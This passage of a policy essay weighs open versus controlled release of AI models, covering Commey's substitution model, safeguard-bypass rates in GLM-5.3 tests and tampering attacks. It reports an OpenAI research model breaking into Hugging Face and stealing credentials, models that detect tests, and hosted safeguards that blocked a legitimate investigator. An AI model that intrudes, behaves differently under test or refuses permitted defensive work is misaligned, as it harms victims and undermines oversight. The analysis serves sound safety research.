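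However, lifting the limit would not slow Anthropic's own research, and it would let others go a little faster. Howard makes a good case for restraint inside Anthropic and for concern about its power, but he doesn't show that unrestricted access would be safer. He would also need, for example, evidence that outsiders would use the models' help to make AI safer or to keep the leading lab in check.

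### The best defence of the limit

Anthropic can defend the limit without claiming that it slows frontier progress much. Its worry about developers with weaker safeguards applies even to those behind the frontier. If a careless company catches up six months later than it otherwise would, governments and safety researchers have six more months to prepare. A longer lead would also let Anthropic stop to fix a dangerous model, and Bostrom feared that a close race would prevent this.

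The limit may also make it easier for a lab to offer wide access. Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected labs to keep their best research models internal to avoid helping competitors. A lab that can block a narrow set of uses has less reason to do that. Anthropic estimated that the limit left 99.97% of Fable's traffic unaffected. If Anthropic would otherwise not have released Fable, the limit gave people far more access than it took away, but Anthropic has not said that this was the case.

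The argument about a longer lead works only if the lab uses the time for safety. A company could instead use it to win customers or start a bigger training run. Anthropic's later delay in training its next model is some evidence that it will give up time. Outsiders could have learned more from a comparison of the computing power Anthropic uses for safety and for capabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that METR planned to check this, but that Anthropic ended the check before METR had reached a conclusion.

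### Should a competitor set the rule?

Anthropic's safety argument and its commercial interest support the same policy. A company would stop rivals from using its best model to catch up whether it feared their recklessness or feared losing its lead. The system card's table of contents lists the limits as "competitive use safeguards", and when Fable came out, Anthropic had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Outsiders therefore can't judge Anthropic's motives from the policy alone, though none of this proves that the safety concern is insincere.

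Anthropic's limits on biology raise less suspicion than limits on AI research, because most of the biologists it turns away are not trying to build a rival to Claude. They can also apply for vetted access. A similar programme for AI research could admit university groups and safety organisations that have no plans to train a frontier model. But Anthropic would still decide which researchers to trust, including whether to trust some of its critics.

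The same conflict of interest affected METR's report. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that had been most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said revealing the causes of the speed-up might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He acknowledged that the material was also commercially sensitive and that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

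There is also some evidence that Anthropic's public account of its progress was too reassuring. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that the company's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

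An outside body could reduce the problem without taking over the whole decision. It could inspect a sample of blocked requests, publish the rate of false positives and hear appeals from researchers. It could also check whether Anthropic applies the rule more strictly to its competitors than to other customers doing the same work. Most of this could be done without publishing anything that would help a rival build a better model.

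However, the reviewer would need guaranteed access. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether companies give it access again. A reviewer with a legal right to see the evidence could criticise the company without risking future access.

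## Who gains capability when a release is withheld?

Withholding a model delays only the people who can't get something similar elsewhere. If a hostile state can build or steal an equivalent and a hospital's security staff cannot, keeping the model private may hold back the hospital for longer than the state. Keeping it private may also deny the capability to many petty criminals who would never have found it on their own. Whether withholding a model prevents harm therefore depends on what alternatives each group has and how each would use the model.

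### What a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add compared with closed models and older technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the method's six steps. An assessor first specifies the threat, works out how much of it exists without open models, and examines the defences already in place. The assessor then presents evidence of what the release would add, considers how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

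Criminals wrote fraudulent emails long before language models existed, and email providers already filter them. An open model adds to the risk from these emails only if it lets criminals send more of them, or more convincing ones, and enough get past the filters.

In 2024, when models were much weaker, Kapoor and colleagues found that research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, was not good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models. They thought people disagreed partly because earlier studies had covered different steps and made different assumptions. Developers and governments have since done far more testing. Before releasing gpt-oss, for example, OpenAI tested how dangerous it could make the model.

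A release can also help people defend themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing AI research helps defenders more than attackers. One factor is whether attackers would discover the same thing anyway, in which case secrecy mostly keeps defenders ignorant. Another is whether an adequate defence is possible, since defenders gain little from knowing about an attack they can't stop.

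Computer security experts had argued for years about whether to publish flaws in software. Publishing them often helps defenders more than attackers, because the software's maker can write a fix and users can install it. Shevlane and Dafoe found that AI researchers had borrowed this conclusion, and warned that it may not hold for AI. If someone publishes a way to imitate voices, for example, no software update can make people better at recognising a fake voice on the phone.

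### Commey's model of who has to wait

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turned these considerations into a mathematical model. A lab has built an AI system that is useful for both attack and defence, and must decide how to release it. Three groups might use it:

- *Sophisticated adversaries*, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or use a comparable foreign model.
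- *Opportunistic adversaries* have few resources and attack mainly when it is cheap and easy.
- *Defenders* are the many organisations and volunteers who maintain and protect software, often with little money.

The lab has four options. Under *controlled access*, it keeps the model on its own servers or admits only approved users. With a *defender-first window*, it gives selected defenders the model early and publishes the weights later. It can also publish the weights immediately, either with safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests or with minimal restrictions. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards from an open model, so the safeguards deter only opportunists, and they sometimes get in the way of legitimate users.

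If the lab keeps control, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find a substitute after a random length of time. The speed depends on a substitution rate, λ. A group with rate λ waits 1/λ years on average, and the chance that it is still waiting after t years is e^(−λt). If the lab publishes the weights, everyone gets the capability immediately. Call the usefulness of that capability q. The expected capability that release adds after t years is then

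q·e^(−λt)

This is the usefulness of the model multiplied by the chance that the group would otherwise still be without one. With Commey's baseline rates, and q the same for everyone, the results after one year are:

| Group | Substitution rate per year | Average wait for a substitute | Capability that release adds after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | q·e^(−0.95), about 0.39q |
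| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | q·e^(−0.70), about 0.50q |
| Opportunistic adversaries | Close to 0 | Very long | Nearly q |

In Commey's analysis, a sophisticated adversary has a 61% chance of finding a substitute within the year if the lab withholds its AI model, so release raises the adversary's chance of having the capability by only 39 percentage points. Defenders take longer to find a substitute, so they gain more from release. Their advantage shrinks if the AI model is better at attack than at defence. In the full version of the analysis, Commey sets the AI model's usefulness at 1.10 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.95 for defenders, which makes their gains about 0.43 and 0.47 respectively.

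The order reverses if defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and sophisticated adversaries at 0.2. Release then adds 3.7 times as much capability to the adversaries as to the defenders. Defenders could find substitutes this much faster if they can easily buy approved access to another company's model and adversaries can't.

### Why a bigger gain for defenders does not settle the matter

Opportunists gain the most in the table, because withholding the model would have kept it from them almost entirely. The effect of release also depends on what each group does with its gains. If a unit of capability does as much harm when used by either kind of adversary as it does good when used by defenders, release produces 0.50 units of good and 1.39 units of harm. If opportunists are so unskilled that their capability does only a tenth as much harm, the total harm falls to 0.49, nearly equal to the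 good. Commey then subtracts a further amount because nobody can recall published weights, and adds benefits unrelated to security, such as privacy and competition.

Commey also shows how the comparison changes as sophisticated adversaries become faster at finding substitutes. Once a lab has published the weights, their speed no longer matters, since they already have the model. If the lab keeps control, greater speed means more harm and less reason to withhold. In a simplified version of the model, there can therefore be a threshold rate, below which controlled access is better and above which open release is better:

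λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ)

Here ρ is the discount rate, which measures how much less future harms and benefits count than present ones. θ is how much worse open release would be than control if adversaries could never get a substitute, divided by the most that faster substitution could do to close that gap. With the baseline discount rate of 0.35, the threshold is about 0.53 when θ is 0.6, which corresponds to an average wait of 23 months. When θ is 0.8, the threshold is 1.4, and release is better only if adversaries find a substitute within about nine months on average.

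If θ is 1 or more, there is no threshold, and control is better however quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. θ is this high when opportunists would do a great deal of harm or when the permanent harm from release is very large. If θ is zero or less, open release is better even when adversaries have no other source, because its other benefits outweigh the harm.

Commey's results depend heavily on the benefits assigned to openness. Open weights with safeguards are given a baseline benefit of 0.34 a year, compared with 0.08 for controlled access. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from data. With all the baseline values, a defender-first window ranks first, followed closely by open weights with safeguards, then controlled access, and finally minimally restricted weights.

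The ranking changes with the inputs. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. Open weights with safeguards ranked first in 44% of them, the defender-first window in 31%, controlled access in 18% and minimally restricted weights in 7%. These shares depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access ranked first in 32%. The result for controlled access depended more on the level of opportunistic misuse than on the speed of sophisticated adversaries. It ranked first in 2.5% of cases where misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and 38% where it was in the highest, compared with 25% where adversaries were slowest and 13% where they were fastest.

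Another important assumption is that each group finds its substitute independently. In practice, the most likely substitute for a withheld model is another developer's open-weight model, which becomes available to every group on the same day. Such a release gives sophisticated adversaries little advantage over defenders. It also gives opportunists a substitute, so they gain much less than q from the original lab's release. The argument that withholding hinders defenders more than adversaries is strongest where adversaries rely on theft or secret development, which are also the cases with the least public evidence.

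### What testers found in GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), shows what such a substitute can do. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks and none of its potentially harmful biology tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

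The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was a little more positive about GLM-5.2. It found that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. But it also found that the model might resist manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models.

Opportunistic misuse depends on how the model behaves before anyone modifies it. In Commey's baseline, safeguards on an open model deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. SaferAI's result suggests that GLM-5.2's safeguards deterred far less, at least on the tasks SaferAI tried. That would make GLM-5.2 closer to a minimally restricted release, which ranked last in Commey's baseline.

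Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company improved on GLM-5.2's coding and agentic performance solely by fine-tuning that model. Anyone else with GLM-5.2's weights and enough skill, data and computing power could have tried the same. Release-day tests of a model may therefore understate what a sophisticated adversary can eventually get from it.

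Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 in September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model could, without human help, build complete exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw, or vulnerability, in software. They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. In their view, the weak safeguards significantly increased the hacking capability available to malicious people.

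*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on a test using flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders, succeeded in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. The article also reports a second test, in which GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 of 100 tasks and GLM-5.2 in none. The comparison with GLM-5.2 is more useful for judging marginal risk, because people could already download that model.

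In a further experiment, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws into an exploit. The model worked for eight hours at a cost of $20.40 and needed 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. The low cost suggests that the expense will not keep opportunists out. But the researcher knew what to ask for and could judge the result, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what a novice could do.

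GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, but other tests put it behind the leading models, including at carrying out a whole attack. Kumari reports that CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, but estimated that it was about four months behind the best American models overall. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical.

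Anthropic's report warrants caution because the company competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers think open models are dangerous. But results from CAISI and Irregular also support the conclusion that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model yet at hacking.

A more substantial reason for doubt is that many opportunists don't own the hardware to run a very large model. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Commey notes that its developer recommends at least 64 specialised processors. People can pay a company to run such a model for them, but that company can monitor its customers and close their accounts. Large open models are therefore more useful to well-funded attackers than to someone with a laptop, at least until smaller models become as capable.

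None of these tests measured how many attacks GLM-5.3 led to. To estimate its marginal risk properly, researchers would also need to know how many attackers lacked a good alternative and how quickly defenders could use the same model to find and fix flaws.

### How an open model helped Hugging Face

GLM-5.2 would process attack material, which also made it useful to a defender. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, stole credentials and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend. Monitoring software that used a language model flagged the break-in, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

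Hugging Face first tried leading models through their developers' commercial services. Analysing the log meant sending them real attack commands, and the services blocked the requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face therefore ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company's systems.

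When Hugging Face published this account, it did not know which model had carried out the attack. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the attack was linked to its own testing. Commey reports that OpenAI's investigation traced the attack mainly to a research model it had never released.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) used the incident to argue against banning Chinese models in the United States. Under a ban, Hugging Face would have had only the American models it had tried first. This is a good argument for letting defenders keep at least one capable open model. It is a weaker argument for every lab opening its best system, because GLM-5.2 was good enough despite being behind the frontier.

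Hugging Face found a substitute almost immediately because Z.ai had already released one, so defenders are not always slow to find them. But Hugging Face is an AI company with its own processors and experts, and a small hospital would have struggled to do the same. Commey points out that nobody compared GLM-5.2 with other models on the same log, and that nobody knows how often hosted services block legitimate defenders.

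Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It recommended that defenders test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Commey suggests an emergency mode in which a hosted service relaxes its safeguards for verified investigators, records everything they do and reviews it later. This would help organisations that can't run a large model, but they would still have to send sensitive data to another company, and anyone who stole an investigator's login could misuse the emergency mode.

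### Giving defenders a head start

A defender-first window is meant to help defenders without helping attackers at the same time. It works only if defenders finish protecting their systems before sophisticated adversaries find a substitute and before the lab releases the model to everyone. Commey calculates the chance of this as

[μ/(μ + λ)] × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which the selected defenders put protection in place, λ is the adversaries' substitution rate and τ is the length of the window in years. In the baseline, μ is 2.5, so defenders need about five months on average. A window of two weeks then succeeds 9% of the time and one of four and a half months 53%. Even an unlimited window would succeed only 72% of the time, because some adversaries would find a substitute first.

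In April 2026, Anthropic gave trusted defenders a head start by letting them use Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, followed between four and five months later. Defenders need about that long on average in Commey's baseline.

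The number of vulnerabilities found shows that the programme was useful to defenders, but not how much safer they became, because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it. Defenders outside the programme also had to wait for others to find the flaws in their software. A better measure of success would be how many systems had received fixes by the time attackers had a comparable model.

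Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for a much shorter period, two weeks, to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen report that the company gave selected partners access in the meantime and planned to offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users. One analyst told them that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly delayed an open release on safety grounds before.

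Two weeks is enough to run tests and fix some urgent flaws, but few organisations could find and patch all their vulnerable software in that time. The added safeguards also seem to have had limited effect. Irregular later reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks, although Anthropic found that the model refused a plainly malicious request. Z.ai can restrict hacking functions to verified users on its own servers, but it can't check who is using a copy of the weights elsewhere.

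Competition also limits how long defenders' head start can last. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. If a lab withholds a model to give defenders a year, another developer may release a comparable one well before the year is up.

### Biology is harder to defend

A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days and send the fix to millions of computers. Biological defence takes much longer. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and a Western country first approved a fully tested vaccine about eleven months later, which was exceptionally fast. Manufacturers then had to produce billions of doses, and health services had to deliver them.

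If biological defenders need four years on average to put protection in place, and adversaries find substitutes at the same rate as before, Commey's formula gives a defender-first window of four and a half months only about an 8% chance of success. Even an unlimited window would succeed just 21% of the time. These figures are rough because nobody has measured either rate, but a head start that helps in cybersecurity could achieve very little in biology.

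Slow defence also weakens the case for open release. Giving an AI model to more defenders does little good at first if they need years to turn what they learn into vaccines, better ventilation or systems for detecting outbreaks. Attackers face delays too, because they need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and an AI model supplies none of these directly. But an infectious disease can keep spreading after an attack and cause losses that no later defence can undo. If those permanent losses are large enough, controlled access is better in Commey's model no matter how quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes.

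An open model's hacking abilities may therefore be acceptable even if its knowledge of biology is not. A developer can't release the weights without releasing both, but it can try to prevent the model from learning the most dangerous material.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models knew much less about the subject than models trained on unfiltered data, but did about as well on unrelated tests. When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, the filtering held up for far longer than safeguards added after training.

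According to Commey, filtering makes a model less useful even to sophisticated adversaries, while teaching it to refuse mainly deters opportunists. A model that refuses may still contain the dangerous knowledge, so an adversary who removes the safeguard gets the full benefit. An adversary with a filtered model has to find the missing material and teach it to the model.

But O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or retrieved by a search tool. Consistent with this, the version of gpt-oss retrained to search the web matched o3 on SecureBio's tests despite OpenAI's filtering. Larger models may also be able to infer some of the missing information from the ordinary science they have learned, and a test on models of 6.9 billion parameters can't rule this out.

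Filtering is less promising for hacking than for dangerous pathogens. To write safe software, programmers need to understand how it fails, so removing everything useful to attackers would probably also make the model worse at programming and at finding flaws for defenders. Far fewer people need detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens, and those who do, such as vaccine researchers, could apply for controlled access to a model that has it.

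## Does open access improve safety research and oversight?

Open access helps outsiders find faults in AI systems, but it does much less to get those faults fixed. Some safety experiments require researchers to change a model's weights or search its training text. Some advocates consider openness a safety measure in its own right because, they argue, it keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. How well that works depends partly on who owns the chips that run the models.

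### Experiments that need an open model

O'Brien and colleagues had to train their own models to test whether filtering keeps dangerous biology knowledge out of a model. They needed models that differed only in the filtered text, and AI companies don't let customers choose the text used in a model's initial training. They then had to attack the models with further training to see how quickly the knowledge returned.

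EleutherAI, the group that set out to copy GPT-3, took part in that work. Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025) quotes EleutherAI's director, Stella Biderman, who strongly believes in research that needs no "buy-in, assistance or funding" from powerful technology companies. She thinks companies may avoid publishing findings that could expose them to regulation or lawsuits, as tobacco companies did with findings about lung cancer.

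Other experiments need only the weights of an existing model. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. They tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model's weights or internal calculations. Fine-tuning undid the best unlearning methods within 16 steps. The tampering results gave a cautious estimate of how often other prompt attacks would succeed.

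Most of the tampering required more than ordinary hosted access, and so did some of the prompt attacks, because they use the model's weights to search for prompts that work. Prompt tests reveal only the dangerous answers that testers find, so a model that passes them may still be dangerous. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls worst-case tests with hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and published it in November.

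Some questions about a model can't be answered without its training data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes its Olmo models with their data, code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes how researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions in the training data can make models appear to improve more than they have. This matters for safety because developers use such test scores to judge how dangerous a model is. Customers of a hosted model can't search its training data for the test questions.

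That study would not have been possible with most open-weight models either, since their developers keep the data private. Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren’t Enough* calls for fully open models partly for this reason. But plenty of safety research needs neither weights nor data. Researchers can use a hosted model to measure how often it refuses harmful requests or to look for prompts that get past its safeguards, as long as the developer doesn't block them.

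### Do the findings apply to closed models?

The finding that a defence fails in a small model usually applies to larger models more reliably than the finding that it works. If a few steps of fine-tuning restore knowledge that a method was supposed to remove, nobody should rely on that method in a larger model without new evidence. Researchers still have to test a method in a large model even if it works in a small one.

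O'Brien's models were small. Larger models tend to be better at using information in a prompt, and Tse and colleagues note that such information can bring back knowledge a developer has successfully removed. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards unlocks more dangerous ability in larger models than in smaller ones. Experiments on small models may therefore overstate how well a defence would work on frontier models and understate how serious its failure would be.

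Experiments on open models can also exaggerate the danger of closed ones. A company that hosts its model can add classifiers, watch for suspicious activity and close accounts. Removing the refusals from an open model doesn't show how often an attacker would get past all of those safeguards.

Some behaviour may appear only in very capable models, and researchers can't study it in weaker ones. For example, frontier models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes safety tests less reliable. If Mozilla is right that open models are about four months behind the frontier, outside researchers may not have to wait long for a suitable one. But a model capable enough for this research is also more dangerous to release.

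According to a 2026 Stanford report cited by The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how much computing power they use for training or how large their datasets are. Outsiders therefore can't tell how closely an open model's training resembles that of a closed one. The research methods are easier to transfer to closed models. Anthropic could run the same tampering attacks on Claude, but outsiders would have to trust its account of the results.

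### Konwinski's argument from error correction

Andy Konwinski, co-founder of the technology companies Databricks and Perplexity, believes many more people must be able to find mistakes for AI to be safe. His Laude Institute held the Open Frontier meeting in San Francisco on 30 June 2026. *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026) describes overwhelming concern there that talent, computing power and data were becoming concentrated in a few closed labs.

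In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, published the next day, Konwinski acknowledges that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but he thinks people have been too quick to accept central control as the remedy. "Safety is error correction," he writes. He argues that medicine, aviation and engineering progressed because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. If AI could threaten the whole species, he thinks more of the best researchers should be studying it, yet increasingly they can work on the most advanced AI only by joining one of a few secretive companies.

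He also argues that good intentions cannot replace a system of governance. His example is Anthropic's hidden limit on using Fable 5 for AI research. He thinks the deeper problem was that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

The experiments on unlearning and on test scores support the first part of his argument, since outsiders did find errors. Correcting them is harder. Regulators can ground every airliner of a type until the manufacturer repairs a dangerous fault, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Tse and colleagues point out that when many applications rely on a few open models, a flaw in one model can spread to all the applications that use it, and a fix reaches only those who choose to install it.

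Medicine and aviation discuss mistakes openly while strictly controlling who can use dangerous technology. Anyone can read an aviation accident report, for example, even though only licensed pilots may fly airliners. An AI lab could similarly open an older model for study and use the findings to fix the models it hosts.

The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues and the framework by Tse and colleagues agree that open-weight models help researchers who can't afford to build their own and let more people check for flaws. Both accept that these benefits can outweigh the added risk. They also agree that a release is irreversible, that users can strip out safeguards, and that small increases in risk can add up over many releases. It remains unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to do harm.

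Fine-tuning can make a model more likely to undermine oversight, and open release lets many more people use the model where it has the opportunity to do so. Bengio and colleagues count both the tendency and the opportunity as conditions for loss of control. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, but that is a weak reason to omit it when open release can affect these conditions.

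### The proposed research commons

Konwinski wants to build a "research commons" as an alternative to the closed labs. It would bring together researchers from many institutions and give them frontier-scale computing power, access to leading models and operational support. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it.

He doesn't propose a budget or an amount of computing power. *The fight to keep AI research in the open* (Heath, 2026) reports that he is spending $100 million of his own money through the Laude Institute, which is separate from the commons. He estimates that a new frontier model costs billions of dollars to train, so the whole $100 million would cover at most a tenth of the cost of one. Universities could contribute little hardware. Marketplace reports that even the best-resourced universities typically have a few hundred advanced processors, while the largest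 technology companies have hundreds of thousands.

argmin's *Public Intelligence*, a July 2026 blog post, is more optimistic about the cost. It estimates that DeepSeek and Moonshot arguably trained their models for less than $10 million, and proposes that a consortium of technology companies supply the computing power for fully open ones. But estimates that low usually leave out staff, data and failed experiments.

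Konwinski admits that the commons will not match the budgets of the largest labs. He hopes scarcity will lead its researchers to better model designs, safety techniques and tests that the labs have overlooked. If those researchers published a much better model design of their own, they would widen access and advance the frontier at the same time. The leading labs might benefit most, because they have the largest training runs. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that this happened with the transformer.

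Konwinski treats the pace of AI as settled, writing that "the frontier will advance" and that only who takes part is still undecided. But even if progress is inevitable, a new and well-funded competitor might still change its speed, an objection that also applies to Clune's argument. Heath also reports Konwinski saying that he worries less about safety than about who gets to define the future of AI.

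A more limited commons could keep the two decisions separate. It could study and attack existing models, build fully open models behind the frontier, and pay for safety tests that universities can't afford. It would cost far less than a frontier lab. Konwinski wants its researchers to be both independent and relevant, but they would have to study weaker models unless the closed labs gave them access to stronger ones.

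### Does wide distribution balance power?

Mark Zuckerberg's argument for openness is more about power than research. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026, he writes that people disagree too much about values for any single superintelligence to be good for everyone. He thinks safety should instead come from many people and businesses having AI agents with different goals, which would check one another as competitors do in a market.

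He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he expects justice would be fairer than it is today. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity, saying that a single owner of superintelligence could break into almost anything, while wide distribution would let everyone strengthen their systems. He thinks the most dangerous case is a lab that trains powerful models and keeps them for itself.

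The comparison works best where one side's AI can cancel out the other's. A court hears both lawyers before it rules, but someone can release a pathogen before defenders have a vaccine. Zuckerberg replies that biological misuse has been rare and that governments should control physical materials. He also says Meta should change its approach if harmful examples begin to appear, but by then it could not withdraw any weights it had released.

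Much of the access he promises would also be hosted. Meta plans to offer free agents to billions of people and sell extra computing power by auction. Both sides in a lawsuit could have AI lawyers, but the richer side could buy more computing power for its own. Meta is also opening some weights. Financial Express reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a laptop, alongside the essay, and promised the weights of its most advanced model within weeks.

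The following weekend, Dario Amodei addressed the same question in a post on X replying to the investor Gavin Baker. He wrote that AI tends to concentrate power regardless of regulation, because more computing power produces better AI. He argued that open weights help somewhat but mostly shift power to whoever has the most chips, which he said means roughly the same leading labs and perhaps the hardware makers.

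Zuckerberg expects defenders to stay ahead of criminals partly because they will have more computing power to run the same models. By the same reasoning, Meta would have an advantage over its users, because it has more computing power than they do.

Amodei's argument is strongest for the largest models, which few people can run themselves. But even for these models, a developer that releases the weights can't cut off people who have copies. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Britain later began to assess how losing access to such models would affect it. Someone with a copy of an open model can keep using it on chips rented from any company willing to supply them. They still depend on other companies, but no single company can take the model away.

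Amodei would rather limit the power of AI companies through fair institutions. He compares these to courts, which can seem elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He favours rules that apply mainly to the leading labs and leave room for open models. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open weights. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, replied that he considers frontier AI "too powerful to centralize", while Amodei considers it "too powerful to distribute". Sacks also said that a regulator would create long queues and hold back American companies.

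Both company leaders have commercial reasons for their positions. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Meta earns its money from advertising and benefits when AI is cheap.

### Vetted access and tiered release

A lab can also give selected researchers more access than the public has. In 2026 OpenAI began offering its top public model free to academics, starting with 10,000 and expanding to 100,000 through 2027. IBTimes UK's *Experts Warn OpenAI's Free AI for 100,000 Scientists* notes that the weights stay closed, which critics say makes it harder to reproduce results and evaluate the model independently. The programme helps scientists use AI in their own work, but it wouldn't let them repeat the unlearning experiments or search the training data.

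Other arrangements are designed for safety testing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI signs AI safety research deal with Poland’s NASK institute* that the two organizations agreed in October to test advanced systems together, find weaknesses and strengthen safeguards. Tse and colleagues argue that outsiders need full access to the weights and internal calculations to audit an open-weight model properly. A lab could offer similar access to a closed model on its own servers. Researchers could tamper with the model without taking a copy, and the lab could repair the faults they found. But the lab would still choose the researchers and could end their access, as Anthropic did when METR was checking how Anthropic divided its computing power.

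Zuckerberg proposes that labs share unfinished versions of new models with the government during training. Government engineers could then start fixing critical systems early. He does not want this to delay releases, so the government would learn about a danger sooner without necessarily gaining the power to stop it.

In a tiered release, access depends on risk. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

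- In the *green* zone, the developer can release the weights. The risk must remain acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards.
- In the *yellow* zone, the developer restricts access or widens it in stages. It might start with approved researchers or offer the model only through its own servers.
- In the *red* zone, the developer suspends or postpones release.

The developer assigns the zone by weighing what the model can do, who might misuse it, where people might run it and how well society could withstand the harm. An unchanged model could therefore become safe enough to open, for example after organisations fix the software it can attack. The framework sets a lower danger threshold for open weights than for hosted models, because hosting allows controls that disappear when people download the weights.

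For the same reason, a staged release that ends with a public download removes many of the controls that made the risk tolerable. The delay reduces the final risk only if people use it to improve their defences, or if testing leads the developer to stop the release. The framework uses GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but Z.ai's two-week delay gave people little time to improve their defences.

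Developers may eventually be able to release some of a model's abilities and withhold others. Tse and colleagues describe research on training selected capabilities into separate modules. A lab could publish the general model and share the module for dangerous biology only with vetted scientists. So far, researchers have shown this only at small scale.

These arrangements differ in what they allow and in who controls access:

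| Arrangement | What outside safety researchers can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Inspect, modify and attack the model | The developer, once and permanently |
| Fully open model | All of that, and search the training data | The developer, once and permanently |
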